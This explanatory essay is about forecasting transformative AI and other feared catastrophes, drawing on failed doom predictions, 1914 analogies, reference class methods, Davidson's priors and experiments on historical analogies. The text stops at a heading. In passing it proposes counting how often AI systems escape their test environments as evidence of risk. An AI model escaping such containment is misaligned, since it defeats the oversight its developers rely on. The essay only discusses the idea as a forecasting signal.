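The speaker was Stanley Baldwin, then a former prime minister, in 1932. The fuller quotation in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, shows that he was talking about aircraft. Baldwin correctly expected another war, but he also expected bombing to end European civilisation, which it didn't. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's population. Readers could count Baldwin as a false prophet or as one of the few who foresaw the Second World War, depending on how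 much destruction they count as a disaster.

Mueller criticises the claim that AI has a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. He jokes that if everyone is still alive in ten years, the alarmists can say they were 90 per cent right. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Philip Ball, traces the current argument to two researchers at Anthropic: Jacob Coxon, who resigned over the danger, and Evan Hubinger, who put the chance at more than 10 per cent.

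The joke identifies a real difficulty. Suppose one person puts the chance at 10 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent, and we find them equally credible today. If humanity survives the decade, we should favour the second person by only about 53 to 47, because both expected survival. Ten quiet years would therefore be weak evidence both against the 10 per cent figure and for Mueller's confidence. Ball makes a better objection, that people have hardly asked where the number came from.

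In Landau-Taylor's account, popular fears of technological doom follow a pattern. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme, and their reasoning for that limited claim is usually sound. Some of them then use looser assumptions to write a vivid scenario in which it happens within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the scenario without its qualifications, and people lose interest after twenty or thirty years. His examples include the bombers of the 1930s, radioactive fallout, overpopulation, pollution and AI, and he thinks the step from "possible" to "soon" is unjustified in every case.

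This is a useful warning about that step, and Landau-Taylor himself says that people should judge each prediction on its merits. But his pattern concerns how fears spread, and a true belief could spread the same way. He also ends with his own forecast, that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilisation, and offers no more evidence for it than he finds in the forecasts he criticises.

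Other versions of the argument are cruder. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. It mentions a 1964 article announcing an age of famine, and writers of the early 1970s who thought the Earth could not support 4 billion people, half of today's population. This is a clear case of selection on the outcome. People don't call a fear a panic once it has proved justified, so a list of panics will contain only mistakes, however many other warnings came true.

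Some of the supposed panics never happened. The investor Sarah Guo has said that people once thought everything from trains to electricity was the end of the world. Victorian doctors worried that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after one killed a repairman in public, but neither group expected humanity to die out. Landau-Taylor found no popular fear of technological apocalypse before the First World War. The closest thing was a worry among Victorian intellectuals that industry would end when the coal ran out, which the public mostly ignored.

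Another common mistake is to count a warning as false when nobody has tested it. In the 1980s, scientists warned that soot from burning cities after a nuclear war would block sunlight and cause worldwide famine. There has been no nuclear war, so the prediction of a "nuclear winter" is untested, unlike Ehrlich's prediction of famines, which failed. Landau-Taylor tries to test the theory indirectly. He reports that smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted, and that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared faster than the models implied. This is the right kind of evidence, although oil wells and forests are imperfect stand-ins for cities.

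The nanotechnology scare is similar. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described how microscopic machines that copied themselves might consume every living thing, an outcome that became known as "grey goo". In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read warning about self-replicating technology, including robots and engineered organisms. Nobody has built the machines Drexler described. Anyone who expected them by now was wrong about the date, but we still don't know what they would do.

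Nobody has built the self-replicating nanomachines of the grey goo scenario, whereas AI developers have already built increasingly capable systems, and the dispute is about what the next ones will do. Grey goo is therefore a good precedent for doubting predictions of when powerful AI will arrive, but not for doubting that it would be dangerous.

### Warnings that worked and disasters nobody could record

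A warning may look false because people listened to it. Palladium counts pollution among the disasters that never came, and says that the normal operation of industry solved it. Yet the same essay reports that most wealthy countries made the necessary improvements compulsory in the 1970s, and that industry replaced the chlorofluorocarbons damaging the ozone layer. Governments acted because people had raised the alarm. Mueller's argument has a similar problem. He approvingly quotes a New York Times editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. But society is unlikely to decide this unless somebody first persuades it of the danger.

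In the table of invented numbers, no disaster followed 475 of the 575 alarms. If 100 of those 475 alarms had led people to prevent a disaster, the experts would have been right 200 times out of 575, or about 35 per cent of the time instead of 17 per cent.

Alarmists could abuse this reasoning by claiming credit for every disaster that doesn't happen. The best check is to compare places that acted on a warning with places that did not. The 1976 swine flu virus also failed to spread in countries that vaccinated nobody, so the American vaccination campaign can't have been what stopped it.

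The year 2000 computer problem is a harder case. Many programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared the programs would fail when 99 became 00. Programmers had been correcting them for more than a decade, the United Nations set up a centre to track progress, and Russia and the United States worked together to prevent mistakes in their missile-warning systems. Very little went wrong, but some countries that had spent much less on repairs also had few serious failures. The work probably prevented a lot of trouble, though perhaps less than the engineers who did it believed.

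Another reply, which applies only to extinction, is that nobody would be alive to record a disaster that killed everyone, so every list of past warnings will show that predictions of extinction failed. People would see the same record whether humanity had been safe all along or extremely lucky. The lists by Mueller, CSIS and Landau-Taylor are therefore little evidence of how likely extinction was.

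The reply doesn't apply to most of the other predictions on those lists. If the famines predicted for the 1970s had happened, survivors would have written about them, and the same is probably true of Morgenthau's war. These failed predictions are still good evidence about how easily clever people talk themselves into predicting catastrophe, and some of the same habits may lie behind predictions of extinction.

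Near misses can help us estimate the risk of disasters that leave no record. If nuclear weapons had been safe all along, we would expect few occasions when a nuclear war almost started, so the Cuban missile crisis is evidence against their safety even though it ended peacefully. Similarly, a count of how often AI systems escape their test environments would be more informative than the fact that none has yet killed everybody.

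### Earlier comparisons with 1914

People have used the 1914 analogy as a warning in several crises since the Second World War, so it has a track record.

President Kennedy used the outbreak of the First World War as an analogy during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. He had recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's account of how the war began, and he told his brother Robert that he did not want anyone to write a similar book called *The Missiles of October*. He drew a policy lesson from the analogy, which was to leave the Soviet leader room to back down, but he made no prediction that anyone could check.

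Miles Kahler published his essay on the 1914 analogy in *Foreign Affairs* at the end of 1979, as US-Soviet relations were worsening. He contrasted two officials in the British Foreign Office before 1914. Eyre Crowe saw every German gain as a British loss, while his colleague Sanderson thought Germany was an ambitious newcomer that needed reassurance. American Heritage's *The 1914 Analogy* draws on Kahler's work. It was evidently written in the 1980s, when some scholars were arguing that a hard line against Moscow was more likely to repeat the First World War than to stop aggression.

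The American Heritage essay lists nineteen features that its own time seemed to share with the years before 1914. They include interlocking alliances, an arms race, plans to strike first, terrorism, rising nationalism, and small allies that might drag their protectors into war. It then points to one difference: none of the major powers wanted a major war, because they all regarded one as suicide.

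A list of resemblances between the 1980s and the years before 1914 included nationalism and terrorism, but no such war came. Odd Arne Westad's list for 2026 includes both as well, and it is shorter. Anyone impressed by his list should also know about the 1980s case, which people will miss if they choose only 1914 as their source case.

In January 2014, Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, compared relations between Japan and China to those between Britain and Germany before 1914. He pointed out that trade had not prevented war between Britain and Germany. Japan and China have not fought since he made the comparison, but Abe gave no date or probability, so their peace doesn't show that he was wrong.

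Only one of the writers who warn of a general war in this debate, Peter Apps, has given a figure that others can check. He puts the chance of a world war within ten years at 30 to 35 per cent. Even an unbroken peace would be weak evidence against such warnings. If the crises around 1962, 1979 and 2014 had each carried a one-in-five chance of general war, the chance of avoiding war in all three would still have been about half. The record is stronger evidence against the view that signs like those of 1914 make war more likely than not. If the odds had been even each time, the chance of avoiding war in all three would have been one in eight.

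### How often technology forecasts come true

Scoring every forecast on an old list avoids selection on the outcome. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel of experts judged fewer than half of them to have happened on time. In computing and communications, the figure was about 80 per cent.

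This is a mediocre result for forecasts that Kahn and Wiener had called very likely, but it is much better than the stories about Wright and Rutherford would suggest. Most of the failures were also of the opposite kind, predictions of things that had not arrived. But the list is not a random sample of forecasts, and two people with the same outlook wrote all of it. It also can't show which inventions they failed to imagine, because it includes only things they expected to happen.

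Forecasters have lately tended to make the opposite error about AI, underestimating its progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how AI systems would score on several standard tests. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecasters expected about 13 per cent by the middle of 2022, and the best system reached about 50. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and AI experts put it at 8.6. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported results at the gold-medal level.

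Answers can also depend heavily on how a question is asked. In a survey of 352 AI researchers that Yudkowsky cites, one group gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group, asked about every occupation instead, said 121 years. Readers of his essay pointed out that the second group had first answered questions about particular jobs, and may have given a late date for all occupations to keep it after the others. Whatever the reason, a reader who saw only the 121-year figure would have thought the researchers much calmer about AI than a reader who saw only the 44-year one.

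Yudkowsky also tells of a conference panel whose members agreed that human-level AI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one speaker chose Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a program must work out that "it" is the trophy. Systems were then getting 50 to 60 per cent right, and the speaker was confident they would not reach 80 to 90. A few months later, Yudkowsky reported that a new method might already have reached 70.

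The forecast seems to have held for its two years, but only narrowly, because in 2019 researchers got a program to about 90 per cent. Although the forecast answered Yudkowsky's question well, it would have been a poor guide to what AI could do a year after the deadline.

Selection also partly explains surprises of this kind. As Yudkowsky points out, the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned as much about how hard chess is for computers as about progress in AI. A list of tests that machines passed early will therefore make AI's general progress look faster than it is.

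Steinhardt's forecasts are more reliable evidence because he chose the tests before anyone knew the results. Forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics but overestimated progress in making image-recognition systems resist pictures altered to fool them.

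## Turning several past cases into a forecast

Planners can forecast the cost of a new railway fairly well from the costs of the many railways already built. Nobody has a comparable list of past cases for transformative AI. A standard formula gives AI either a 4 per cent or a 75 per cent chance of changing the world as farming and industry did, depending only on which of two sets of past technologies it is applied to.

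### Forecasting a project from others like it

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once helped design a course on decision-making for Israeli high schools. He asked each team member how long it would take to prepare a proposal, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a colleague with long experience of new courses to think of similar projects. The colleague recalled that about 40 per cent of those teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, and he thought this team was probably below average. The project took eight years. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell the story from a 1993 article by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo.

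People take what Kahneman and Lovallo call the inside view when they forecast by adding up the steps they can foresee in their own plan. To take the outside view, they ignore the plan and look at how similar projects turned out. The story illustrates the difference well, but it is weak evidence that the outside view works better, because it might not have become famous if the team had finished in two years.

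Reference class forecasting is a formal version of the outside view. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed it for public works. A planner collects finished projects of the same kind, records how far each went over its estimate, and corrects the new estimate for those overruns. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and two colleagues published figures for 258 transport projects, in which railways cost an average of about 45 per cent more than planned and roads about 20 per cent more. A planner with an estimate of £1 billion for a railway should expect to spend about £1.45 billion. A government that wants to be 80 per cent sure of staying within budget can set aside enough to have covered the overrun on four out of five past railways.

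The method works because the results of finished projects already reflect strikes, soft ground and ministers who changed their minds, so the planner doesn't have to imagine them. But it needs many similar cases. One disastrous tunnel would dominate an average of two projects but make little difference to an average of 50. A planner can also learn almost nothing from two projects about how widely results vary.

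Some experimental evidence supports looking at similar cases. Green and Armstrong describe a 1994 study in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 123 people to predict when they would finish a computer assignment. Most were too optimistic. Those asked to think of similar situations were less optimistic, and they were twice as likely to finish by the time they had predicted. But in a 1993 study, McIntyre, Achabal and Miller used past sales promotions to forecast new ones, and their forecasts were no better than an expert buyer's.

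### How structured analogies work

When there are only a few similar cases, people tend to pick one that supports what they already think and stop looking. Officials relied on the example of Milford Haven in Wales when the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show it was safe. In February 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

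Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong designed a procedure to prevent this. It separates the people who supply the past cases from the person who turns them into a forecast:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes if that is feasible.
2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know of similar situations.
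3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert lists the likenesses and differences, rates each case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The administrator derives the forecast by a rule chosen in advance, such as taking the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

On one completed form, an expert had to forecast how a hostile bid for a telephone company would end. The expert rated three past cases for similarity, giving a bank takeover 8, a merger of government agencies 4 and a merger of two facilities 3. The bidder for the bank had succeeded at close to the original price, so under the rule that outcome became the forecast.

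### The test on eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong tried the procedure on eight real disputes, each with three to six possible outcomes. They disguised the disputes where necessary so that experts would not recognise them, and excluded the answers of experts who did. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Guessing | Experts' unaided judgment | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
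| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Sports players' pay demand | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's complaint about a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer's investment in new plants | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Two countries' dispute over river water | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
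| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Unaided experts did hardly better than chance, while the procedure outperformed them in seven of the eight disputes. The published version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), gives the same averages.

The advantage may be smaller than it looks. Some experts asked to use the procedure could not think of any similar case, and the researchers counted their 44 forecasts as unaided judgment. Those forecasts were right 34 per cent of the time on average. Combining them with the 97 forecasts from experts who did think of a case gives an accuracy of roughly 42 per cent for everyone asked to use the procedure. That figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to try it, because they can't know in advance whether their experts will think of a similar case.

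The result also depends on the rule used in the last step. Green and Armstrong tried four other rules that used all the cases the experts had listed, which were right only 39 or 40 per cent of the time. They had settled on their own rule before the test, so they did not pick it for its score. But with only eight disputes, it is hard to tell whether the closest case is a better guide than the whole list or their rule did better by chance.

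Experts did best, averaging 60 per cent correct, when they could think of two or more similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. That average comes from only 23 forecasts, about three for each dispute, so changing one answer in a dispute with three forecasts would move it by about four percentage points. Experts with more general experience, at least five years as conflict specialists, did slightly worse with the procedure than those with less.

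A companion paper, Green and Armstrong's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 by novices and found the experts little better. The structured-analogies test also had 106 unaided expert forecasts of eight conflicts, so the two papers probably share the same expert forecasts and aren't separate tests of the experts. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, forecasts made with high confidence were right 28 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent of those made with low confidence.

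Later work supports the method, but more weakly. In 2015 Konstantinos Nikolopoulos and colleagues reported that structured analogies improved accuracy by 8.4 per cent over unaided judgment in forecasting the effects of unusual events. Groups of experts who discussed the question together improved accuracy by 54.4 per cent. Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration, although they let the experts decide how to collaborate. The procedure probably helps somewhat, but it should not be the only method anyone uses.

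For AI, this method suits questions about what particular people will decide, such as whether a company that has paused its training will keep pausing once a rival overtakes it. The possible outcomes are clear, and some executives have direct experience of a similar decision because they have withdrawn a product while their competitors kept selling. Nobody has direct experience of a case resembling transformative AI as a whole, so the 60 per cent result can't apply to forecasts of that.

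### The same formula with two reference classes

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a probability from a small number of cases. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, introduces it with Laplace's problem of the sunrise. Suppose someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past three days. The simplest estimate, the share of days on which it rose, would make another sunrise certain, which is far too confident after three days. Laplace began by treating every possible chance of a sunrise, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely, and then adjusted for what had happened. The result is the rule of succession:

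probability of success in the next case = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

After three sunrises out of three, the rule gives a probability of 4/5, or 80 per cent. It has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one success and one failure.

Suppose the question is whether AI will permanently speed up the growth of the world economy, as farming and industry did. One possible reference class is general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone take their definition of these from a 2005 book by the economist Richard Lipsey and two colleagues, which lists 24 of them. If none of the 24 had such an effect by itself, the rule gives a probability of (0 + 1) / (24 + 2), or about 4 per cent.

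Another possible class is events that removed the main limit on growth. Farming let people grow more food than they could gather, and industry gave them far more power than muscles, wind and water could supply. AI might remove the limit set by the number of people available to think and work. Growth sped up in both past cases, so the rule gives a probability of (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 75 per cent.

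Either estimate is easy to change by reclassifying or adding a couple of cases. Lipsey's list includes the domestication of plants and the steam engine, which are the beginnings of farming and industry. Counting both as successes raises the estimate from 4 per cent to 3/26, or about 12 per cent. The class of two has the opposite problem. It is selected on the outcome, since people notice that something was the main limit on growth when growth speeds up after its removal. Writing and printing also removed limits, on how much knowledge people could store and share, and adding them as two failures lowers the estimate from 75 per cent to 50.

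The imaginary cases also matter a lot when there are so few real ones. The record contains no successes, so the whole 4 per cent comes from the imaginary success. In the class of two, the imaginary cases count as much as farming and industry combined.

A forecaster who chooses general-purpose technologies as past cases has already assumed that AI is a tool like the others, while one who chooses farming and industry has assumed that it could remove the main limit on growth. People disagree about which assumption is right, and the formula can't settle that. A forecaster who gives only the final percentage hides the choice of cases, which is the part of the argument that most needs defending.

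### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson made a much more detailed forecast from farming and industry in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He fitted estimates of world output over two million years to three periods of steady growth, which he called modes: hunting, farming and industry. Output grew a few hundredfold in each mode before the next one took over, and it grew about a hundred times faster in each mode than in the one before.

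Hanson concluded that the pattern weakly suggested a new growth mode within the next century, in which the economy would double in days. If the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, one growing a hundred times faster would double in about 55 days. He later argued that machines able to replace human workers were the most likely cause.

Hanson was right to call the suggestion weak. This record contains only two changes of mode, which is too few to tell whether a hundredfold increase is a regular pattern or a coincidence. The early figures are also partly guesswork, because economists have to infer Stone Age output from rough population estimates.

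The forecast also depends on how far back the record goes, so choosing the length of a trend is much like choosing a reference class. Davidson points out that income per person in the United States has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt that growth is about to speed up. But several economic models fitted to much longer records of world output predict that growth will speed up greatly this century.

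In 2026 the world economy is still growing by about 3 per cent a year, a rate that would double it in about 23 years. This does not suggest that a new growth mode has begun, but Hanson allowed a century for one to appear. His theory also implies that the change could come quickly after a long period of ordinary growth, so a few more normal years would be very weak evidence against it.

### Davidson's forecast from past research

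Davidson wanted to know how likely AGI would seem to someone who ignored everything about how AI works. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard each year only how much effort researchers had put in and whether they had succeeded. He defined AGI as programs that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

He first tried Laplace's rule, counting each year as one attempt. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in 2021 and about a 20 per cent chance of success by the end of 2036.

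Davidson rejected this answer because the rule sets the chance of success in the first year at 50 per cent. In 1956 it would have given a 91 per cent chance of AGI within ten years. Counting each month, rather than each year, as an attempt would have raised that to 99 per cent, although the research would have been the same.

He therefore replaced the 50 per cent with an estimate based on past research. If the chance in the first year is 1/N, then after n failed years it is roughly:

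chance of success next year = 1 / (N + n)

With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance after 64 failures is 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 comes to about 4 per cent. (The full formula has another setting for how quickly failures should change the forecaster's mind, but within the range Davidson favours it makes little difference.)

To choose the first-year chance, he compared AGI with four reference classes:

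| Reference class | Evidence | First-year chance | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | At most two so far | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | A guess that few would succeed within ten years | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
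| Famous unsolved problems in mathematics | Records of how long they stayed unsolved | About 1/170 | Least |

The forecaster had the best data on mathematical problems, the class he thought least like AGI. The class he thought most relevant listed only successes, so he had to guess how much to correct for failed projects. Another class treats farming and industry as two events spread over thousands of years, which makes another such event seem unlikely in any one year. If the same two events are counted as two successes in two attempts, the rule of succession gives AI a 75 per cent chance of success.

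Davidson settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He then counted each 1 per cent increase in the total AI research ever done as one attempt, instead of each year. The number of researchers was growing fast, so this meant more attempts by 2036 and raised the forecast from 4 to 8 per cent. Counting increases in the computing power used for the largest AI systems raised it to 15 per cent.

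His central estimate combined the three methods and allowed a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible. The resulting probability of AGI was about 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Plausible assumptions gave a range of 1 to 18 per cent for 2036.

The calculation also shows that 64 years of failure are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Someone who thought at the start that AGI would probably take centuries would not have expected it by 2020, so its absence should barely change their forecast. A sceptic who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1 per cent must have thought from the start that it would probably take many hundreds of years.

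### Objections, and the view from 2026

Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, explains that his basic model treats every year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. This is unrealistic, because researchers build on earlier work and could hardly have succeeded in 1957. Davidson also tested models in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. When he kept the chance of success within the first century the same, the yearly chances after about 50 years of research were within a factor of two of the basic model's. But those models assumed no knowledge of how many steps were left, and someone who knew that several difficult steps remained would estimate a lower chance.

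A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the same guide on the forum LessWrong, argued that the idea of a "first trial" makes no sense for AI and that the result is useless. The objection to a "first trial" is partly about wording, because a first-year chance of 1/300 amounts to saying that researchers had an even chance of building AGI within about 300 years, which is a meaningful belief. But there is hardly any evidence for choosing 300 years over 100 or 1,000, and the forecast for 2036 falls from 9 per cent with 100 years to 1.5 per cent with 1,000.

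Another comment, under the announcement *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, noted that the same reasoning should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and treatments that outpace ageing. Applying it to such projects is a good way to test the method. If ten of them each had a 1/300 chance of success every year, we would expect about one success every 30 years, which is believable. At 1/50, we would expect one every five years, which is too often to be believable. Davidson used a check of this kind to limit his estimate, though he put little trust in the exact numbers.

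Davidson calculated that if there was still no AGI at the end of 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8 per cent to 4.6 per cent. Most experts in 2026 think AGI is far more likely than he calculated. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 per cent, whereas Davidson put it at 20 per cent. They define AGI differently, but the difference is too small to explain the gap.

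The experts know what AI systems have learned to do since 2020. Davidson deliberately left out that kind of evidence and offered his figure as a starting point for people to adjust, so quoting it in 2026 as his considered forecast misuses it.

At least one of Davidson's inputs is also out of date. His central estimate assumed that developers would spend no more than $1 billion on computing for a single system by 2036. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2024 that models costing about that much to train were already in development. Davidson's most aggressive scenario allowed for $100 billion, so the method can handle faster growth, but someone would have to rerun it with the new figures.

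### How often technologies jump ahead of their trend

Past cases can also help with the narrower question of whether AI will improve steadily or in sudden leaps. In 2020 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reported on 37 technological trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. They measured each leap in years of progress at the previous rate. If the record for the longest bridge had been growing by 2 metres a year and a new bridge beat it by 200 metres, that would be a 100-year leap.

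One study found ten events that each clearly advanced at least one measure by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. They included the first nuclear weapons, the steamship Great Eastern, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first non-stop transatlantic flight.

The study found ten events in 37 trends, but the chance that a new technology will make such a leap is probably lower than the 27 per cent this suggests. The researchers had asked people to suggest cases of sudden progress, so their list probably contains more of them than a random sample would. The trends also cover very different lengths of time, some of them centuries, and a leap in any one decade must be much less likely than a leap at some point in the whole record. The study is good evidence that large leaps can happen, but it gives only a rough upper limit on how often they do.

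A leap in performance may also take time to have wider effects. Before 1858, a message took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by ship. A cable laid that year cut this to hours, but the cable failed within weeks, and there was no lasting service until 1866. An AI system could make a similar leap on a test long before it was reliable enough for a hospital or an army to use.

### When trends in AI should count for more

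Davidson says his method is useful only when there is no better evidence. For example, the announced release date of the next iPhone, if there is one, is a better guide than how long earlier models took. He describes two situations in which better evidence usually exists. In one, we can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as engineers could when they forecast the number of transistors on a chip. In the other, there would be clear signs long before the event, so we can rule it out for the near future if those signs are absent. This is how we know there will be no large city on Mars next year.

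AI meets the first condition for some questions but not others. Researchers can measure how systems score on a mathematics test and how quickly the scores are rising. For a forecast of next year's scores, that record should count for far more than the history of electricity or farming. But the test has to stay the same, and the trend should already have lasted longer than the period being forecast. Even then, the trend can mislead. If progress in mathematics had been slow before 2021 and then sped up, the earlier trend would have misled the people whose forecasts Jacob Steinhardt collected.

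We have no scale for measuring progress toward AI's effects on society. We don't know what score on any test would correspond to an economy that doubles every year, or to a government that loses control of its weapons. Past cases are still worth consulting, particularly on how long companies and armies take to reorganise.

Most forecasts need both kinds of evidence, and the stronger the direct evidence, the less the choice of reference class matters. As an invented example, suppose someone finds evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is going to transform the economy as if it isn't. A person who started with a 4 per cent probability of transformation should then move to about 29 per cent, and one who started at 75 should move to about 97. They would still disagree a great deal. If the evidence were a hundred times as likely, they should move to about 80 and 99.7 per cent, and both would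 expect a transformation.

A rising test score is rarely evidence that strong, because we would also expect scores to rise if AI were only as important as electricity. Better evidence would be an outcome that only one side expects. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades, would be surprised if companies across the economy reorganised around it in two or three years. Someone who expects a new growth mode should be surprised if AI could do nearly all office work but the economy kept growing at 3 per cent for another 20 years.

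## How analogies sway the people who use them

A forecaster who applies a formula to a list of past technologies has chosen that list deliberately, but people who compare AI with the summer of 1914 often have not searched for a comparison. It came to mind, or someone suggested it. Experiments show that a past case can change the advice people give, sometimes because of an irrelevant resemblance. The effect on public opinion is modest. Records from the Vietnam War suggest that analogies influenced how the American government fought more than whether it fought.

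### Irrelevant resemblances

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich ran three small experiments for *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). In the best known, 42 political science students recommended how to resolve an invented international crisis. Irrelevant similarities between the crisis and past conflicts influenced their recommendations.

According to later accounts of the experiment, students read about an aggressive state threatening a small democracy. Some read that refugees were fleeing in railway boxcars and that officials would hold a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read about refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students given the Second World War cues were more inclined to intervene, yet the two groups gave much the same ratings when asked how closely the crisis resembled each war.

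The name of a meeting room is irrelevant to whether a country should be defended, but it affected the students' judgment, apparently without their realising it. People who say that 1914 has not influenced their view of AI may likewise be sincere but mistaken.

In the other two experiments, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. The comparison swayed the coaches even though they judge players for a living. The experiments are good evidence that the effect can happen, but the samples are too small to give a good estimate of its size.

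### Casting the Gulf War

In 1991, when the United States went to war with Iraq over its invasion of Kuwait, supporters of the war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler and opponents compared the Gulf to Vietnam. In *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) used the Hitler comparison to study how people match the participants in two wars. They explain that superficial similarities largely determine which past case people remember, but once people have a case in mind, they pay more attention to causes and relations.

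Over the first two days after the war began, 122 students in California tried to match the people and countries in the Gulf to those of the Second World War. The researchers told them to assume that Hussein was Hitler, whatever they thought of the comparison. The main analysis covers the 42 who gave a full set of plausible answers:

| | The United States of 1991 is the wartime United States | The United States of 1991 is wartime Britain |
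|---|---|---|
| President Bush is Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| President Bush is Churchill | 6 | 13 |

Students could reasonably match Bush with Roosevelt, who led the same country, or with Churchill, who also opposed the aggressor early. Of the students, 81 per cent matched the United States of 1991 with the country of the leader they chose. The choice also affected how they matched other countries. Among those who matched the United States with its wartime self and found a match for Saudi Arabia, half matched Saudi Arabia with Britain. None of those who matched the United States with Britain did so.

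In a second experiment, 76 other students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but each emphasising different people and countries. Students who read a history that stressed Churchill and Britain usually chose that pair, and those who read one that stressed Roosevelt and the United States usually chose them. The other two histories paired Churchill with the United States or Roosevelt with Britain. Most students who read those chose the leader their history stressed, but matched him with his own country. Of the 50 students who gave clear answers, 88 per cent chose a leader and the country he led.

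Someone can therefore influence how people interpret an analogy without saying anything false, by choosing which facts about the past to include. The experiments also show that people need to know little history to use an analogy. In the first experiment, a third of the students couldn't find a match for Bush, the United States, or both.

People who compare the present with 1914 also feel pressure to fill every role. Once they cast China as imperial Germany, they more or less have to cast the United States as Britain and find a country to be Austria-Hungary. Odd Arne Westad gives that role to Russia. He has reasons for this, but readers should check them separately, because a country can be given a role simply because the others are taken.

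Spellman and Holyoak write that it would be no great exaggeration to say "the United States went to war over an analogy". Their experiments can't support this claim, because they measured how students matched the participants, not whether the comparison made anyone favour the war.

### What an analogy adds to a speech

Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024, *Learning From Yesterday, Today*) directly tested whether historical analogies persuade people, in three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans. Participants read about a foreign policy problem and a president's response. In some versions, assigned at random, the president justified his decision with a historical analogy. The analogy raised the belief that he had picked the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points on average.

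That could matter in a close vote. An analogy did better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but no better than an appeal to expert advice. People seem to have responded more to his having a reason than to history in particular. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), therefore treats analogies as one of many ways for leaders to win support.

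Blair and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies mostly found weak effects or none. Outside an experiment, a president's opponents also offer their own analogies, as they did in the Gulf War debate.

### The history that officials remember

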